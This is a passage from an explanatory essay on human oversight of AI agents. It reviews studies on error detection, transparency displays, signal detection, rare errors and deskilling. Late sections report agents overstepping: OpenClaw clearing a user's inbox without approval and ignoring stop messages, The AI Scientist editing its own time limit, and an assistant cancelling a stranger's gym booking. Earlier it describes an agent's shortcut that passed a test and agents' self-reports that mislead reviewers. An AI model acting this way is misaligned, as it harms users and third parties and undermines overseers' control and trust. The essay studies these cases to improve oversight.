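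Limits set in advance can reduce harm even when the overseer is slow. Zhu and Cai include limits on rate and cost in the *harness*, the software that surrounds an AI model and controls what it can do. If an agent can issue at most ten refunds a minute, a user who looks every 60 seconds and needs 8 seconds to respond can stop a run of wrong refunds after about 11 of them. A daily limit of 50 refunds would cap the damage even if nobody looked.

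Some limits, such as barring an agent from the customer database, remove the need for an overseer to have time to step in. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted safe corridors for aircraft flying home, so that their safety would depend less on a crew's decision under pressure.

But limits protect only against dangers somebody foresaw. Uber allowed its cars to drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or snow. The car in Tempe was within all these limits when it hit the pedestrian.

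## What does the overseer need to see?

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, but that was of little use without information that could identify the Tornado. An overseer's position doesn't determine what information they get. Two programmers at the same permission prompt have different chances of catching a bad command if one sees only the command and the other also sees how many customer records it would delete. Their *d* depends on what else they can see, how detailed it is, when they see it and where it comes from.

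### Five views of one task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. In one task, the agent had to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year.

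The table lists several ways a user can follow such a task, with examples of what each could show and what it would leave out.

| View | What the user sees | An error the user could catch | An error the user would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find both sets of prices, then compare them over four visits | The plan leaves out one of the children | The agent can't find a child's price later and guesses it |
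| Single action | A request to click "buy" | The agent is about to spend money | The agent never ticked the box for local residents |
| Live trace | Each page and action as it happens | The agent guesses a price while the user is watching | The agent never opened a page with better information |
| Summary | The main steps and the prices used | The agent counted three visits | One of the listed prices is a guess |
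| Finished answer | An amount in dollars | The amount is absurd | The amount is wrong but plausible |

If the agent's guess for one child's ticket is $5 too low, the calculated saving over four visits will be $20 too low, but the figure will look as plausible as the correct one.

Several of these errors happened in the study. Twelve employees of a large technology company ran the aquarium task and two other tasks, and ten of the twelve aquarium answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had estimated a child's price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also tended to assume that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

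These participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and read a record of every step. They had more ways to intervene than most overseers have, but many didn't notice that anything needed correcting.

### New displays, same errors

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 participants to judge finished answers and presented the agent's work in three ways. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A cited summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick next to each requirement the agent had apparently met.

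| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had the easiest ones. But judging by their explanations, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows a reasonable step the same way whether the agent carried it out well or badly, which may be why the flowchart did poorly.

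A third study, with 12 new participants, was a fairer test. It compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with a new one that linked a specification to the agent's full record. Every participant used both displays, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants gave the correct verdict 73% of the time with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came from right answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one. Catching an error took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one, but with 13 cases each, this difference could be chance.

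The new display also changed how sure people were of their verdicts, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Verdict | Average confidence, ordinary display | Average confidence, new display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer tended to have doubts. A company could have used those doubts, for instance by asking reviewers to pass uncertain cases to a colleague. With the new display, people were as confident about the wrong answers they accepted as about the right ones. This is a bad sign for a tool meant to help reviewers, though the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors per display.

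Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. People in a hurry at work would probably redo the task less often.

### The agent's own account

One likely reason for the misplaced confidence is that the ticks were based on the agent's own record. The researchers wrote the specifications by hand but followed that record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick.

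An overseer who sees only the agent's own account can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. In the first study, one participant used the agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have caught the error by glancing at the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

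An agent can't report an error it hasn't detected. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists two versions of this problem in industrial automation. The automation may fail to detect a broken component and continue towards its goal, or its own activity may mask the fault.

Suppose a coding agent makes 100 harmful mistakes and reports 40 of them. An overseer who sees only the reports can catch at most 40, however carefully they read. If a separate count of customer records before and after each run reveals half of the other 60, the overseer can catch up to 70. The count helps because it doesn't depend on what the agent noticed. A second report by the same agent would probably leave out many of the same mistakes.

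The overseer's judgement can also lose its independence. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that people can assess a system effectively only if their judgement is at least partly independent of it. For example, someone who estimates the cost of four aquarium visits before reading the agent's answer can compare that answer with their own estimate.

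### One fly for the whole group

An independent check of the result still isn't always enough. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had data from a video of fruit flies near a small light. It had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and with it off by calculating an average for each fly, then averaging across the group.

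The agent produced a tidy file, and its figures were close enough to the known answer to pass the laboratory's test. When the team examined the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Passi and Singh call the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The team knew the answer because it had built the task as a test. In real research, nobody knows the answer beforehand, and the next stand-in fly might be unusually slow. An overseer could then catch the shortcut only by looking at what the agent did with the data.

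The overseer needs a record of the agent's actions, such as the code it ran and the output. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is a poor substitute. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. For a similar reason, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code ignores the agent's explanations.

### Transparency in nuclear control rooms

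Human-factors researchers have tested whether overseers do better when a system shows them more of what it does. They call this *transparency*, which usually means making a system's activities, goals and reasons visible to the people who supervise it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

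The first two experiments concerned automation that manages individual parts of a plant, including controllers, which regulate things like temperature and pressure, and interlocks, which block certain unsafe actions. The more transparent versions showed automatic activity next to the component on the crew's displays. They also had dedicated displays for following controllers and automatic programs in detail, and gave verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

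*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that this helped the crews respond to problems faster, detect more deviations in the plant and achieve more of their goals, and made the work feel less demanding. In the second experiment, the crews also rated their situation awareness higher when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

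The third experiment used the automated start-up from 2009, in which a single system ran the whole plant. Some crews had to infer from the plant's measurements what the automation was doing. Others had two extra displays that showed its current step, alerts, upcoming actions and history. These displays gave them information similar to what the user of an AI agent gets from a plan and a running log.

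The extra displays didn't improve the crews' situation awareness, workload or success in reaching their goals. Crews with the displays also detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks of their own. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with agent-like automation.

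The third experiment differed from the others in several ways, so it can't show which difference mattered. The automation did much more, and most of the information about it was on separate screens. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the crews had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. Crews with more practice or better-placed information might have benefited.

The result is still a warning about long agent logs. While programmers read a log, they aren't looking at the database or the web shop, where harm would show up. In an example from Passi and Singh, a system of five agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, longer than most people would need to look up the answer.

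The first two experiments suggest that showing each action next to the thing it affects may help. For instance, a coding agent's software could mark changed lines in the payment code itself, or show the number of customers affected beside a command. Nobody tested this in the nuclear simulator, but it would at least keep the overseer looking at the system that needs protecting.

### How much is too much?

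More information can overload people. Bond tested three levels of transparency in an autonomous system and found that participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased, while their situation awareness stayed the same.

This doesn't seem to be the usual result. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, including the nuclear ones, and only two found that transparency increased workload. When people had to accept or reject a system's proposals, transparency tended to help them tell good proposals from bad ones. These findings are relevant to permission prompts, although 12 of the 17 experiments used participants who weren't experts in the task. There was too little evidence to draw a clear conclusion about people who only monitored a system.

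The kind of information also matters. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis in which transparency greatly improved accuracy but also made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence is useful when the automation is right but dangerous when it is wrong. In one of the paper's own experiments, showing people an automated aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit. A confidence rating comes from the system itself and gives the overseer nothing to check.

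Letting people choose how much information they see does not seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that greater transparency made people use automation more accurately, but those who could choose their own level did no better than those with a fixed one.

Hiding too much can be worse than showing too much. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down when it climbed too steeply. The software worked silently and was left out of the pilots' manual. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated it, and the pilots had to counteract a system they couldn't see. The paper contrasts this with electronic stability control in cars, which also works silently and saves thousands of lives a year.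 Drivers don't normally have to correct stability control, but Boeing's design relied on pilots to step in if the software activated wrongly. It is therefore reasonable to hide automation only if nobody will ever have to correct it.

### Selecting what to show

Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that it highlights the few signs that an overseer should step in. They saw a good example in the biology laboratory, where an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked the data with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds and doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

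The same plot can fail to show another error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The plot still looks right because the legs still alternate. A selective display helps with the errors its designer had in mind. To catch others, the overseer needs access to the full record and some reason to open it, such as a rule to examine a few runs at random.

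When there are many cases, somebody also has to choose which ones the overseer sees. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which would cover about a quarter of the conversations if every student had one a week. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations by features such as length, a page for sharing cases with other tutors, and an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback.

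The tutors liked the filter because it let them choose more interesting conversations, which made a dull job more bearable. But a long or interesting conversation doesn't necessarily contain a serious error. Faas and colleagues studied how the tutors experienced the work but didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it is unclear whether the filter improved oversight or only morale.

The tutors were also unsure how the assistant should behave, and one realised they had seen a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. They couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers had used it to revise the assistant's instructions only once, as one of the six changes, and most of the tutors' comments had no visible effect. An overseer in this situation needs to see a clear standard for what counts as an error, because without one, two careful reviewers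 can reach opposite verdicts on the same conversation. They also need to see what happened after they reported the last error, because otherwise they have little reason to stay careful.

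## Which errors can an overseer detect?

An overseer with a clear standard and a good display will still catch some errors and miss others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the error itself. They gave 36 people who knew Python the same coding agent, screen and power to change the agent's work, and varied whether the code was correct.

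Each participant used the agent to write six short functions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that sets off no warning and passes the visible checks. In the last two, the error was bad enough to make the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They couldn't hand in a task until the code passed the checks, but the instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

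Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who went to more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
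| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The rates are rough because each task had only about 12 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8% and 75%. Effort doesn't explain it either, since participants spent less time on the billing task (6.1 minutes on average) than on the class times (8.7 minutes). The refund error may have been easier to find because most people know what a refund should do to a bill, while the error in the class times was a "less than or equal to" sign where the code needed "less than".

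In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the people who missed the defect rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore couldn't find most of these errors by asking its reviewers which cases they were unsure about.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that a longer review would have caught the missed defects.

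### Looking for the right thing

Few of the misses happened because participants skipped the review. In 65 of the 71, they did more than the required check. The next table shows how far they got in the review.

| Outcome | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
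| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested for any specific error in the code. In the billing task, the supplied example ran correctly, and so did a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should then be zero. To run that test, a participant had to consider that the agent might have mishandled refunds.

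Participants recognised 32 of the 71 defects, so *d* in the earlier formula was about 45%. They fixed 28 of those 32, so most of the unfixed defects remained because they had not recognised them.

The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results on the first three tasks. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice may explain part of the gain. The 28% figure is probably closer to ordinary work, where nobody has just told the programmer that code which passed its checks was wrong.

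### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures, but they give no success rate to compare with the 39%. Participants also had to get the checks to pass before moving on, so they could hardly ignore the problem. A failing check makes an overseer's job much easier because it shows that something is wrong before the overseer has thought to look.

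A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the 11 attempts came from six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success is enough to restore trust.

### Sensitivity and threshold

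The number of errors caught is an incomplete measure, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch them all. Researchers can use *signal detection theory* to measure both how well people tell bad cases from good ones and, separately, how readily they object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

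In the theory, every action gives the overseer some impression of danger. Harmful actions give a stronger impression on average than harmless ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two sets are. The *threshold* is how strong an impression has to be before the overseer objects. Objecting to a harmful action is a hit, and objecting to a harmless one is a false alarm.

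The simplest version of the model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses, treats both groups as bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity is then the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. Psychologists write sensitivity as *d*′, which is different from the *d* in the earlier formula. The hit rate corresponds to *d* × *a* in that formula.

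Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a programmer objects to 80% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The programmer's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. The first row of this table shows the results for 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful.

| Programmer | Sensitivity | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Share of objections that are right |
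|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 2.9 | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Higher threshold | 2.9 | 51 | 200 | 20% |
| Higher threshold and better sensitivity | 3.7 | 80 | 200 | 29% |

Harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that, even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 25 of every 26 objections are wrong. Colleagues who keep waiting for harmless commands to be approved will probably ask this programmer to object less. If the programmer cuts false alarms to 0.2% without getting better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, the hit rate falls to about 51%.

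The higher threshold avoids about 1,800 needless refusals but lets through 29 more harmful actions, so it is better only if a harmful action is less than about 60 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be true of a badly formatted report, but not of a lost customer database. To refuse fewer harmless actions and still stop 80 harmful ones, the programmer needs better sensitivity, which might come from more skill, a better display or errors that are easier to see.

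Real reviewers can be far less sensitive than this invented programmer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the scores an AI system had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct scores, which implies a sensitivity of about 1.1. At that sensitivity, catching 80% of the errors would mean objecting to nearly 40% of the correct scores. The share of errors the experts caught rose from 29% for scores that were wrong by two points to 55% for scores that were wrong by four.

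A hit rate alone, such as the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, can't show whether sensitivity or the threshold is the problem.

### When errors are rare

In the Python experiment, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect. A good agent makes harmful mistakes much less often, and people tend to miss a larger share of things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

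Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people set a much higher threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity didn't change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

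Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and few studies went below 1%. Looking for a knife in an X-ray image is also different from reasoning about code. But the results give good reason to expect programmers to object less readily as agents improve.

Raising the threshold makes sense for someone who wants to make the fewest mistakes. In the table above, the higher threshold reduces the programmer's total mistakes from 2,018 to 249, although missed harmful actions rise from 20 to 49. That increase is a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it often is in oversight.

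A more reliable agent can still be safer overall. At the miss rates from the first experiment, a person checking 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if half the images had one, but only 3 if 1% did. However, the person would contribute less, catching 70% of the targets rather than 93%.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. Both explanations could be partly right, but a person whose mind wanders may need a break, while someone with too high a threshold needs a reason to expect errors.

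Most remedies have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. This also increased false alarms, as expected if it lowered the threshold without improving sensitivity.

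Constant feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold shifted more when they learned the correct answer after every search, probably because the answer was nearly always that there was nothing to find. The statistics tutors needed to know what happened to their reports, but telling a reviewer after every approval that all was well could teach them to stop objecting.

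Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that combining more people's judgements usually reduced misses, but increased them in one test where only 10% of the items were targets and individuals already missed more than half of those targets. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65%. Letting any one of them stop the action would reduce misses to about 22%, but any one reviewer's false alarm would also stop the action.

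### The overseer's skill

In the Python experiment, participants who rated themselves as beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so one more fix would have raised the beginners' figure by about eight points, but the overall trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041). The beginners were not correspondingly less confident.

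Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing someone to oversee a coding agent should therefore look for programming skill, not just daily use of agents.

Automation may make such people harder to find. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators must monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Diagnosing the fault requires understanding, and taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates when people don't use it.

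Monitoring also requires skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for. The programmers who reran the supplied example had much the same problem, since they never thought to test a refund.

### Does routine use of AI wear skills down?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

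The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI system arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But the researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in the middle of the study, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been busier. Detection rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return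 to normal after an unusually good period.

A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

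| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last, but the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

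Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a change in effort better than a loss of skill, and doctors with an average of 27 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it.

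A temporary effect can still matter to an employer. A programmer who works with an agent every day is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, and might check code less well for as long as they use it. But both studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI, not whether they notice when a working AI system is wrong.

Relying on AI is riskier for people who are still learning. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which learners who delegated their coding to AI scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who used it to ask about concepts did better. The paper also warns that AI can most easily take over the routine repairs and small features that used to turn junior developers into senior ones. A company could then run short of capable reviewers even if no experienced programmer lost any skill.

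### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider alternatives and solve problems themselves, so they get less practice in the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

Careless review can also create a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, such as whether a user approves an answer. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

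*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that do research. Training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, which reviewers haven't learned to expect.

An invented example shows how this could lower *d* without any loss of skill by the overseer. An agent makes 50 conspicuous errors and 50 silent ones, and its overseer catches 90% of the conspicuous errors and 30% of the silent ones, or 60 in all. Training then removes 45 of the conspicuous errors but only 5 of the silent ones. At the same detection rates, the overseer now catches 18 of the remaining 50 errors, so *d* falls from 60% to 36%. The agent is still safer, because 32 errors get through instead of 40.

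Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but don't think these will solve the problem, because people need the skills that are at risk in order to use them.

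The argument that overseers catch fewer errors after months of supervising agents is plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect, such as developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows a decline in error detection. In the Python experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. That is weak evidence against the argument, since 36 people are too few to reveal a small difference and frequent users may have started out as better programmers. A convincing test would follow the same overseers for months and measure both how many errors they catch and how often they flag correct work as wrong.

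Mitchell and colleagues recommend, among other remedies, that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and write down their own view before they see the agent's. A programmer, for example, could list what might go wrong with a billing function before opening the agent's code. If the list included refunds, the programmer would know to test them.

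## Can the overseer stop the system, and is the overseer free to?

A programmer who has found the missing refund in a billing function still has to do something about it. Whether they act and whether the action works in time (*a* and *t* in the earlier formula) both depend on what people loosely call the authority to override. That authority combines three things: permission to stop the system, a control that works, and the freedom to use it. The rules may allow an overseer to stop a system when the overseer has no working control. An overseer with both permission and a working control may still not be free to use it, because they could lose their job for doing so.

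In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish *causal power* from *self-control* and hold that an effective overseer needs both. Causal power excludes "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. A position label such as "on the loop" implies that the overseer can intervene, but it doesn't show whether the control works or what happens to people who use it.

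### The Ethiopian Airlines crash

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. It was the second of two 737 MAX crashes in which a faulty sensor activated software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

The pilots had full permission to overrule the software, and they could do so with a pair of switches that disconnected the electric motor moving the stabiliser. According to the April 2019 preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the first officer called for these switches about 35 seconds after the software first moved the stabiliser. The switches prevented the software's next command from having any effect.

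But stopping the software didn't undo what it had already done. The stabiliser had been at 4.6 units on the cockpit's scale before the software moved it, and the pilots had brought it back only to 2.3 when they disconnected the motor. The same switches also disabled the thumb controls pilots normally use to adjust the stabiliser, so they could move it only with a hand wheel. The first officer tried the wheel about a minute later and said it wasn't working. The engines were still at take-off power, and at high speed the force of the air on the tail makes the wheel very hard to turn.

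About three minutes after the software's first command, the flight recorder registered two short movements from the thumb controls, so the crew had apparently reconnected the motor. This also reconnected the software, which pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground within half a minute.

In their final report, from December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators named the software's repeated commands as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that the software was a cause but thought the investigators had given too little attention to the crew. It argued that the pilots could have kept control by using the thumb controls more fully before disconnecting the motor, and by reducing engine power. The US aviation regulator had mentioned using the thumb controls this way in a directive it issued after the first crash.

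Even if the NTSB is right, the override worked only if the crew took the right steps in the right order before the aircraft got too fast, all while a stall warning shook the captain's control column. A ground test would have found nothing wrong with the switches or the wheel. To find out whether an overseer has the means to intervene, one has to test the controls in the conditions an error would create.

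### An agent that didn't stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had trouble stopping an AI agent on her own computer. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to do nothing until she agreed. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that the agent began clearing out old emails anyway. Yue sent it three messages from her phone, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She then ran to the computer and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, shut down the processes by hand. By the agent's own count, it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

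Yue believed she was in the loop, but her approval rule was only a sentence in the chat. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a large inbox fills that space, the agent's software compresses the earlier text. According to Tom's Hardware, this is why the agent lost track of the rule. Nothing in the software made the agent wait for her approval, so by Baum and Laux's test she was on the loop, and her stop command didn't work from her phone.

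She had tested the same arrangement on a small inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was too large for the safeguard from the trial, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The trial left out the condition in which the safeguard would fail, as a ground test of the 737 MAX's hand wheel would.

The wording of her messages may have mattered too. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognised a plain "stop" directly, without relying on the AI model to obey it. In a release that month, OpenClaw (2026) added more phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and it now also lists "stop don't do anything". All three of Yue's messages would trigger a stop today. But the phrase has to be the whole message, so a frightened user who writes "stop, those are my tax records" may still fail to stop the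 system.

A control outside the chat can also fail if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, in which users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A time limit is dependable only if it is kept somewhere the agent can't edit.

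### What a late intervention can still save

Overseers often step in after some of the damage has happened. How much they can still achieve then depends on *reversibility*, or how much of the damage somebody can undo:

harm prevented = harm still to come + *r* × harm already done

Here *r* is the share of the existing damage that can be undone. Suppose an agent sets out to delete 1,000 emails and its user stops it after 800. If the deletions are permanent, *r* is 0 and the user saves only the remaining 200. If the deleted emails go to a trash folder, *r* is close to 1 and the user can save nearly all 1,000.

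Being slow to press stop matters much less when deleted emails go to a trash folder, because the overseer can restore them until the email service empties it. Yue's agent had trashed and archived her emails, which people can usually reverse, so her loss may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. The software's changes to the stabiliser were also reversible in principle, but the Ethiopian pilots could not reverse them with the controls and time they had left.

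A 2026 case in Australia shows what happens when *r* is 0. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and later to move him up the waiting list. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking system that let one user cancel another's reservation, and used it to remove a stranger from the list.

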